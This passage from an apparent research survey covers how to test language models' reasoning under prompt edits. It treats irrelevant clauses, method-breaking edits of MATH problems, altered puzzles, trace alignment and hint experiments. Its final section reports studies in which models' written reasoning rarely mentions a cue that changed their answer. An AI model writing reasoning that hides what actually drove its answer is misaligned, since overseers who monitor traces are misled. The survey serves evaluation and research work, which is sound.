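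GPT-5.5 then judged whether each of the 945 clauses was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. On these, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was also in the 2024 study, so newer models can't fully explain the difference from that study's results, and the choice of clauses must matter a great deal.

Some of the discarded clauses were clearly faulty. One said that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which should change the number of points. A model that used this information would have been right, but its answer would have been scored as wrong. Other clauses were fairer. One gave last month's sale price, which a careful reader would ignore when asked for today's price.

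Using a language model to select the clauses also makes the test easier for language models. If GPT-5.5 tends to judge irrelevant clauses relevant, it will discard the clauses that would expose this weakness in similar models. Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses, and the two judges agreed poorly (kappa 0.32). One kept 12% of the clauses and the other 36%, but the losses were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. With only 117 questions, the test could have missed a loss of a few points.

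The rerun is good evidence that ambiguous clauses caused much of the apparent failure, and that Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 usually ignore a clause that plainly doesn't apply. A tester would have to give people the same questions to find out whether the models go wrong more often than people do on clauses like the one about the kiwis. The question is ambiguous if most people also answer 185, but the models' error is real if nearly all people answer 190.

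### Edits that break the solution method

A model can pass a test with new numbers by remembering the method for a familiar type of problem. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American school competitions. Mathematically trained PhD students edited each problem in two ways, changing only a few words or symbols each time. The simple edit changes the answer but keeps the method, while the hard edit makes the original method stop working.

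Both kinds are relevant changes, so a model that repeats the published answer fails either way. Huang and colleagues tested 18 models, all from early 2025 or before:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
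| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The results for MetaMath are a clear case of recall. The MATH dataset has separate problems for training and testing models. MetaMath solved 32.3% of the original training problems but only 7.3% after a simple edit. On the test problems, it scored 5.2% before the edit and 7.8% after. It had apparently learned solutions to particular training problems that it couldn't apply even to close variants.

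By contrast, o1-mini did as well after simple edits as before, so it wasn't just repeating published answers. Its loss of 16 points on the hard edits could mean that it kept using a familiar method. But the edited problems were also harder, and a model with no memory of the originals might have scored just as low, so the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Huang and colleagues read some of the wrong solutions. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen from a round table of ten were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first and third must each have been sitting next to the second. The three must still have been in consecutive seats, but now the second presenter must also have been in the middle. This has a probability of 1/3, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3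 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

In 20 attempts, the model was right half the time, and about a third of its mistakes were of this kind. It could solve the problem, but not reliably. A reader who saw only one output might have concluded either that the model reasoned correctly or that it recited the old solution, depending on which attempt they saw.

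Huang and colleagues estimate from 20 errors per model that this kind of memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. With samples this small, the 95% interval for o1-mini runs from about 22% to 61%. The errors came only from problems where the model had solved the original or the simple version, so the percentages don't apply to all of a model's mistakes.

Adding the original problem and its solution to the prompt helped nearly all the models with the simple edits. On the hard edits, it corrected many answers but made many right ones wrong, and most models gained less than five points. Huang and colleagues conclude that the original solution misled the models in some cases. Some of these changes are probably sampling noise, since a model that solves a problem half the time will often switch between right and wrong on the same prompt.

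These results don't show how 2026 models would do on the edited problems, which they may find much easier. Epoch AI's *Math competitions*, a comparison of models on contest problems, reports that several now score above 95% at difficulty levels 2 to 5 on its ten-point scale. Greater ability would make the test more informative, because if a model solves nearly all unfamiliar problems of the same difficulty but fails an edited one by using the old method, difficulty is no longer a good explanation for the failure.

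### Altered versions of famous puzzles

Famous puzzles are a stronger test of recall because their answers appear often in training data. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, only one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. The first choice is right 1/3 of the time, so switching wins 2/3 of the time.

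If the host instead opens a door with a goat before the contestant picks one of the other two, each remaining door has a probability of 1/2, so switching makes no difference. A model that still recommends switching has given the answer to the original problem, which we call under-sensitivity to a relevant change.

*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) cites a benchmark of simple problems with changed key conditions as evidence that models recite solutions instead of reasoning. MATH-Perturb measures this more directly by counting the wrong answers that match the answer to the original problem. For 15 of its 18 models, these made up fewer than 10% of the errors on the hard edits. The exceptions, o1-mini and two Gemini 2.0 models, were among the strongest. They made fewer errors of other kinds, so the matches made up a larger share of their errors. Some of the matches may also have been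 coincidences.

A model can also carry over the original problem's question rather than its answer. One original problem asks for all integers that satisfy an equation, and the edited version changes the equation and asks for only the smallest solution, which is 10. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the changed equation correctly but gave both solutions, 10 and 13, as the original problem requires. "Reciting" describes this error poorly, because most of the solution was new.

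None of this evidence covers models released in 2026, so we can't assume that those models still make these mistakes. A tester can check with a few prompts, but a wrong answer to one altered puzzle has several possible causes. The altered version may be harder. The model may also treat the change as a misquotation, just as a person might. Stating in the prompt that all the details are intentional makes the second explanation less likely.

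To separate recall from difficulty, the tester can write a new story with the same logic as the famous one. For Monty Hall, this could be a clerk with three sealed boxes, one of which contains a contract. The tester then asks both stories with the original and the changed condition. Suppose the accuracies are:

| Story | Original condition | Changed condition | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous puzzle | 98% | 60% | 38 points |
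| New story | 90% | 86% | 4 points |

The changed condition lowers the score by only 4 points in the new story, so it isn't much harder in itself. The other 34 points lost in the famous story depend on that story, as we would expect if the model were recalling the usual answer. If both rows had shown a loss of 38 points, difficulty would be the better explanation. The new story should be about as long as the famous one, and the tester should use several stories and several puzzles, since any single one may be unusual. Keeping them unpublished is safest, because a model could also learn the answers to well-known variants.

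### Which designs rule out most

A pass and a failure can each have several explanations, and the designs differ in how many they exclude:

| Design | What a pass makes unlikely | What could still explain a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings without known answers | Dependence on the exact wording | Ambiguity, sampling noise, a slip |
| Rewordings with known answers | The above, and a consistent error | The same |
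| New numbers, same method | A remembered answer, a fixed default | Harder arithmetic, a slip |
| An irrelevant clause | A habit of using every number | A clause that seems relevant |
| An edit that breaks the method | A remembered method | A harder problem |
| Famous and new stories, each with both conditions | Recall of the famous answer | The model assumes a misquotation |

The most informative tests combine relevant and irrelevant edits to the same item, use new items, and have answers that people have checked. The combination matters because a model may respond to a relevant fact for the wrong reason. If the price is the only fact that changes, a model can pass by refusing every claim above $50 without reading the policy. Changing the limit as well exposes this:

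| Price | Limit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| $42 | $50 | Yes |
| $62 | $50 | No |
| $42 | $40 | No |
| $62 | $70 | Yes |

A model that looks only at the price can get at most two of the four answers right, because each price appears once with "yes" and once with "no". A model that looks only at the limit can get at most three. Random guessing gets all four right once in 16 attempts, on average. The tester can then reword each version and change the restaurant, neither of which should change the answers.

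Contrast consistency counts a set of prompt versions as passed only if every answer is right. This exposes shortcuts, but a set can also fail because of an occasional slip. Sampling several outputs for each version helps distinguish the two. If the model is right in about 19 of 20 outputs for every version, it makes occasional slips. If it is right every time on three versions and wrong every time on the fourth, it is probably following a rule that fails in that case.

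The test items should be new, because a model could have learned all four answers from a published test. The policies should be new too, since familiar rules with new prices test only whether the model can apply a method it already knows. Even then, the results apply only to the kind of problem in the test. A model could pass every set above and still fail on a claim for a €48 dinner, because none of the claims in those sets requires currency conversion.

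## What comparing written reasoning adds

A reasoning trace can reveal that a model took a shortcut to a correct answer. If the policy allows claims up to $70 and the model compares a $42 claim with $50 in its trace, it has used the wrong limit, even though its "yes" is correct. Comparing traces can also show where two runs diverged, or that they reached the same answer by different steps. But a trace is also an output, and it can leave out whatever determined the answer.

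### Aligning two traces

The tester splits each trace into steps and notes the quantities, the operation and the result of each one. Steps that do the same job are then matched, even if they come at different points. Take the claim for three dishes at $12, $14 and $16, which total $42. Here are three invented traces:

| What the step does | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the prices | Steps 1 and 2: 12 + 14 = 26, 26 + 16 = 42 | Step 2: 12 + 14 + 16 = 42 | Steps 1 and 2: 12 + 14 = 26, 26 + 16 = 52 |
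| Compares the total with the limit | Step 3: 42 is under 50 | Step 3: 42 is under 50 | Step 3: 52 is over 50 |
| Checks the receipt | Step 4: attached | Step 1: attached | No such step |
| Answer | Yes | Yes | No |

If we matched steps by position, A and B would seem to differ from the first step onward, although they contain the same reasoning. One wrong sum separates A from C, but they share most of their words, so a score based on word overlap or embeddings could easily rate them as more alike than A and B.

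That sum is the first substantive difference, meaning the first matched step with a different quantity, operation or claim. The type of difference helps diagnose the error. C shows the same addition as A with a different result, which is an arithmetic error. If C had included the $16 dish twice, the operation itself would be wrong.

For agents, matching the state of the task after each action can be better. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) does this for agents that use websites, comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. The first wrong step was most often opening the wrong item's page (33% to 79% of cases, depending on the agent).

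The tester should also record each trace's length in tokens and the point where a possible answer first appears. Everything after that point is checking or reconsidering, so a trace can get much shorter without losing any of the steps that produced the answer.

As with answers, the tester has to compare how often the written reasoning differs in substance between runs of the two prompts with how often it differs in substance between repeated runs of one prompt.

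### Four combinations of trace and answer

After an edit that shouldn't matter, each pair of runs falls into one of four groups. The reasoning in two runs counts as the "same" if the steps don't differ in substance.

| Steps | Answer | What the tester can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The edit had no visible effect on this pair | Both runs may contain the same error |
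| Different | Same | The answer survived a change in the steps | Whether both sets of steps are valid |
| Same | Different | The answer doesn't follow from the steps in at least one run, or the comparison missed something | Which of these is true |
| Different | Different | The written reasoning diverged before the answer did | Whether the edit caused the first difference, and whether that difference caused the new answer |

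Different steps that lead to the same answer are not a fault if both sets are valid. A model could subtract the price of each dish from the $50 limit and find $8 left over, which is as good as adding the prices. But a trace that computes 12 + 14 = 28 and then 28 + 16 = 42 reaches the right total only because its two errors cancel out, and a test that checks only the final answer would pass it.

When the steps look the same but the answers differ, the tester should check the numbers first, since a single changed digit is easy to miss. If the numbers match and one run still answers "no" after writing that 42 is under 50, its answer contradicts its steps.

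After a relevant change, the traces should differ at the edited fact. If the price rises from $42 to $62 and the model wrongly says "yes", the answer alone can't show whether the model overlooked the edit or compared the numbers incorrectly. A trace that still uses $42 suggests the first failure, and one containing the claim that $62 is less than $50 suggests the second.

Finding the first difference doesn't show what caused it. To test whether the prompt did, the tester can cut a trace off at some point and have the model continue it several times under each version of the prompt. The text before the cut is identical, so a consistent difference in the continuations must come from the prompt.

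### Irrelevant text and shorter traces

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, used this method to study why irrelevant text makes traces shorter. They gave five reasoning models the same problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, or as the second question in a conversation that began with an unrelated problem. They also tried putting two problems in one prompt. The table shows what happened on the science questions of GPQA, compared with the problems alone:

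| Model | Trace length after Shakespeare | Accuracy, points | Trace length as second question | Accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −44% | −3.0 | −62% | −1.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −44% | −1.5 | −63% | −5.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −66% | −20.7 | −58% | −5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −16% | 0.0 | −74% | −0.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −31% | −3.6 | −58% | −8.4 |

The traces became shorter in every case here and in all but one case on a second benchmark of olympiad mathematics. The exception was Kimi K2, whose traces grew by about 3% when the problem came second in a conversation.

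Trace length is a poor guide to accuracy, though. Gemini's traces became 74% shorter and its accuracy fell by less than a point, while gpt-oss-120b's traces became 66% shorter and its accuracy fell by more than 20 points. An invariance test on Gemini's answers would have found almost no change, even though the model wrote far less reasoning. Shorter reasoning may be harmless on problems that the model solves easily. When Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 mathematics problems 50 times each on two of the models, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones.

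Most of the missing text came from the end of the trace. When the Shakespeare passage preceded school competition problems, Qwen3-32B wrote 12% less before its first candidate answer and 36% less after it. The model was also more likely to stop once it had stated an answer. It mentioned the passage only briefly, to dismiss it as irrelevant, and its traces showed no signs of confusion.

The shorter traces might have contained less checking because they differed from the start. To rule this out, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from finished traces and had the model write 64 new ones under different prompts. Within those tokens, 21% of the traces ended when the prompt contained only the problem, 26% when it also contained 128 tokens of irrelevant text, and 46% when it contained 16,000. The word "wait", which often introduces a check, appeared in 11% of the continuations without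 irrelevant text and in 5% of those with the longest passage. Since the reasoning up to the cut was identical, the irrelevant text must have made the model stop sooner.

More reasoning may not fix the problem. Rodionov and colleagues report that self-checks worked less well with irrelevant text in the prompt, even when they forced the model to check its work. *Lost in the Noise* found that more reasoning made performance worse when the prompt contained distracting material. Perhaps the kind of irrelevant text matters, since a plausible but useless tool result is harder to dismiss than a passage of Shakespeare.

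### Suppressing one word in the prompt

A much smaller change to the input can also redirect the reasoning. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured how much each word of a prompt influenced the response by deleting one word at a time and recording how far the average log probability of the original response moved. They then asked the model about each word in turn, starting with the most influential, to see whether it would say its response depended on that word. They stopped at the first word it called irrelevant.

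They suppressed this word by zeroing the stored numbers that carry its information to later tokens, then had the model answer again. The word stays in place, so the other words keep their positions. Some of its influence can remain because the model has already combined it with the words that follow it in the prompt.

For Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K, they compared the responses before and after suppression at three levels:

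| Comparison | Share of questions with a suppressed word |
|---|---|
| The first word to differ was a number, a logical term or a named thing | 45.3% |
| The trace changed substantively, according to a judge model | 29.4% |
| The final answer changed | 23.0% |
| – from wrong to right | 13.5% |
| – from right to wrong | 4.6% |

The remaining 4.9% must have gone from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy rose by 8.9 points, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have missed more than half of the changed answers. Even if every new answer came with a substantively different trace, at least 6.4% of the questions must have had a different trace and the same answer. The paper doesn't report how many questions fell into each of the four groups, so readers can't tell how often the answer changed without the judge noticing a change in the trace.

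These figures don't prove that meaningless words control the model's reasoning. Across their experiments, Jiang and colleagues suppressed words such as "sentences", "final", "concise" and "short", which came from the instructions around the problem. Suppressing a request for a short answer could let the model write more of its working, which would be a reasonable response to a changed instruction. The paper doesn't compare trace lengths. In a timing test on five questions, Qwen averaged 3.4 seconds both before and after suppression, which suggests similar lengths, but five questions are too few to be sure.

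The trace comparison also lacks a control. In a separate experiment, suppressing the most influential word that the model had called irrelevant raised accuracy from 72.3% to 81.2%, but suppressing the least influential one also raised it, to 74.5%. Some of the gain may therefore come from disturbing the prompt in any way. To interpret the 29.4%, we would need to know how many traces change after suppressing a word with little influence.

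### Agents that begin with the same action

An agent alternates between reasoning and actions, such as searches, so a monitor that checks only its first action could miss a later change. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) looked for such delayed changes in models that reasoned step by step or worked as agents. They compared paraphrases and synonyms, which we call wording changes, with reordered sentences, new formatting and added irrelevant sentences. They call the first group "meaning-bearing" edits because these alter the words that carry the content.

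Across 68 combinations of model, benchmark and way of working, paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer 19.7 percentage points more often than other edits matched for size. Zhang and Guo then compared reasoning traces from 1,800 runs of another model, Qwen2.5-14B. The first step was about equally stable under both types of edit. From the second step on, the reasoning resembled the original less after a paraphrase or synonym than after the other edits. Similarity was 0.06 lower at step 2 and 0.09 lower at steps 3 and 4. Zhang and Guo call this "stealth divergence".

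Zhang and Guo's way of aligning the traces may explain part of this. They compared steps by position, so step 2 was always compared with step 2. If a paraphrase leads the model to split one calculation into two, every later step moves down one place and looks different, although the reasoning is the same. One also can't tell from a lower similarity score whether any quantity or operation changed.

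Paraphrases and synonyms had a small and uneven effect on how long a trace stayed off its original course. In the new model, the trace stayed off course 0.17 steps longer after these edits. In the original ten models, the difference was 0.38 steps on GSM8K, close to zero on harder mathematics, and −0.17 steps on questions that require several documents. Only the GSM8K result was significant.

Another version of the paper, *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?*, discloses these weaknesses more openly. Its abstract retracts two unspecified earlier claims about the mechanism because they failed to replicate, and reports that the main result was no longer significant under a stricter method that accounted for related observations. *AgentDiff* presents the same experiments without mentioning the retractions.

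The average difference in answers, 19.7 points, is also less secure than it looks. Without the Qwen models, the average fell to 11.1 points, so the 20 Qwen combinations must have averaged about 40. Yet the difference was around 1 point in the new model, which is also a Qwen. A small Qwen model wrote the paraphrases and a slightly larger one checked them, so some paraphrases may have changed the original meaning. When a different model rejudged a sample of the answers, paraphrases and synonyms had the larger effect in only 20 of 36 combinations.

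The traces meant to explain why answers change come from a model whose answers hardly reacted to the type of edit. The pattern of a stable first action followed by different reasoning is worth testing for, but this study doesn't show that it leads to different answers.

### Why a trace may not report what moved the answer

All these comparisons use what the model wrote, which may not be what determined its answer. Hint experiments test this directly. The tester adds a cue that points to a particular answer, then checks whether the model's answer follows the cue and whether the trace mentions it.

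Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, established the method with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They used two kinds of cue: reordering the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always "(A)", and having the user suggest an answer. When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the answers they had been led to, and only one of 426 such explanations mentioned the cue.

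Those models were not trained to reason at length before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, repeated the test on models trained to do so. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer placed in the question's metadata. When the hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

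Such percentages need a correction for sampling noise. Suppose a model approves the $42 claim 90% of the time, but only 70% of the time after the user adds "I think the answer is no". If we sample one output for each prompt, the answer changes from "yes" to "no" in 27% of pairs (0.9 × 0.3). But if we ran the original prompt twice, the answer would still change from "yes" to "no" in 9% of pairs (0.9 × 0.1). The cue can therefore explain only about two thirds of the switches, and even a model that reported every real influence would mention the cue in only about that share. Chen, Benton and colleagues adjust their scores for chance switches. A tester should also add a neutral sentence of the same length to a third set of prompts, for the same reason that an edit to a fact needs a matched paraphrase.

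One objection to using hints is that a model can copy a suggested letter without any written working, so a trace that omits the hint may still be a good record of a calculation that the model can't do without writing it down. A low rate of acknowledgment is good evidence that traces can omit an influence, but it doesn't show how often they omit the steps of a long calculation.

It is also unclear what should count as acknowledgment. A trace might mention the professor's opinion and reject it, or mention it and rely on something else. *Towards Agentic Failure Analysis* illustrates the difficulty with newer results on GSM8K. It measured how often an inserted bias turned a right answer into a wrong one, and how often the trace referred to the inserted text:

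| Model | Right answers that became wrong | Traces that referred to the inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.2% | 75.0% |

The two models were about equally resistant, but Claude's traces mentioned the inserted text far more often, in about three quarters of trials. That rate covers all the trials, and in nearly all of them the bias didn't make a correct answer wrong. In 1,000 trials, about 12 of Claude's answers would have become wrong and about 250 traces would have left out the inserted text, so Claude could have left it out in all 12 of those cases. To judge whether traces report what changed the answer, we need the rate of acknowledgment among the answers that changed, as in the study by Chen, Benton and colleagues.

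Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that models wrote coherent arguments for logically contradictory answers even when nobody had inserted a bias. This finding addresses another possible objection, that inserted hints are artificial.

Asking a model what influenced its response is no substitute for an experiment. Jiang and colleagues asked the model whether a response depended on each prompt word whose deletion had clearly changed the response's probability. The answer was "no" for 9% to 68% of these words, depending on the model and benchmark. The question encouraged this answer by describing common words such as "the" and "and" as almost always filler. It also asked whether the response used the word's meaning, so a "no" can be right even if deleting the word changes the probabilities.

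A tester who can edit the trace can check whether the answer depends on it by changing a step and letting the model finish. In the claim for three dishes, we could replace the written total of $42 with $52. If the model then answers "no", its answer depends on the written total. If it still answers "yes", it may not have used the total, or it may have corrected the error. A continuation such as "wait, that adds up to 42" would suggest a correction.
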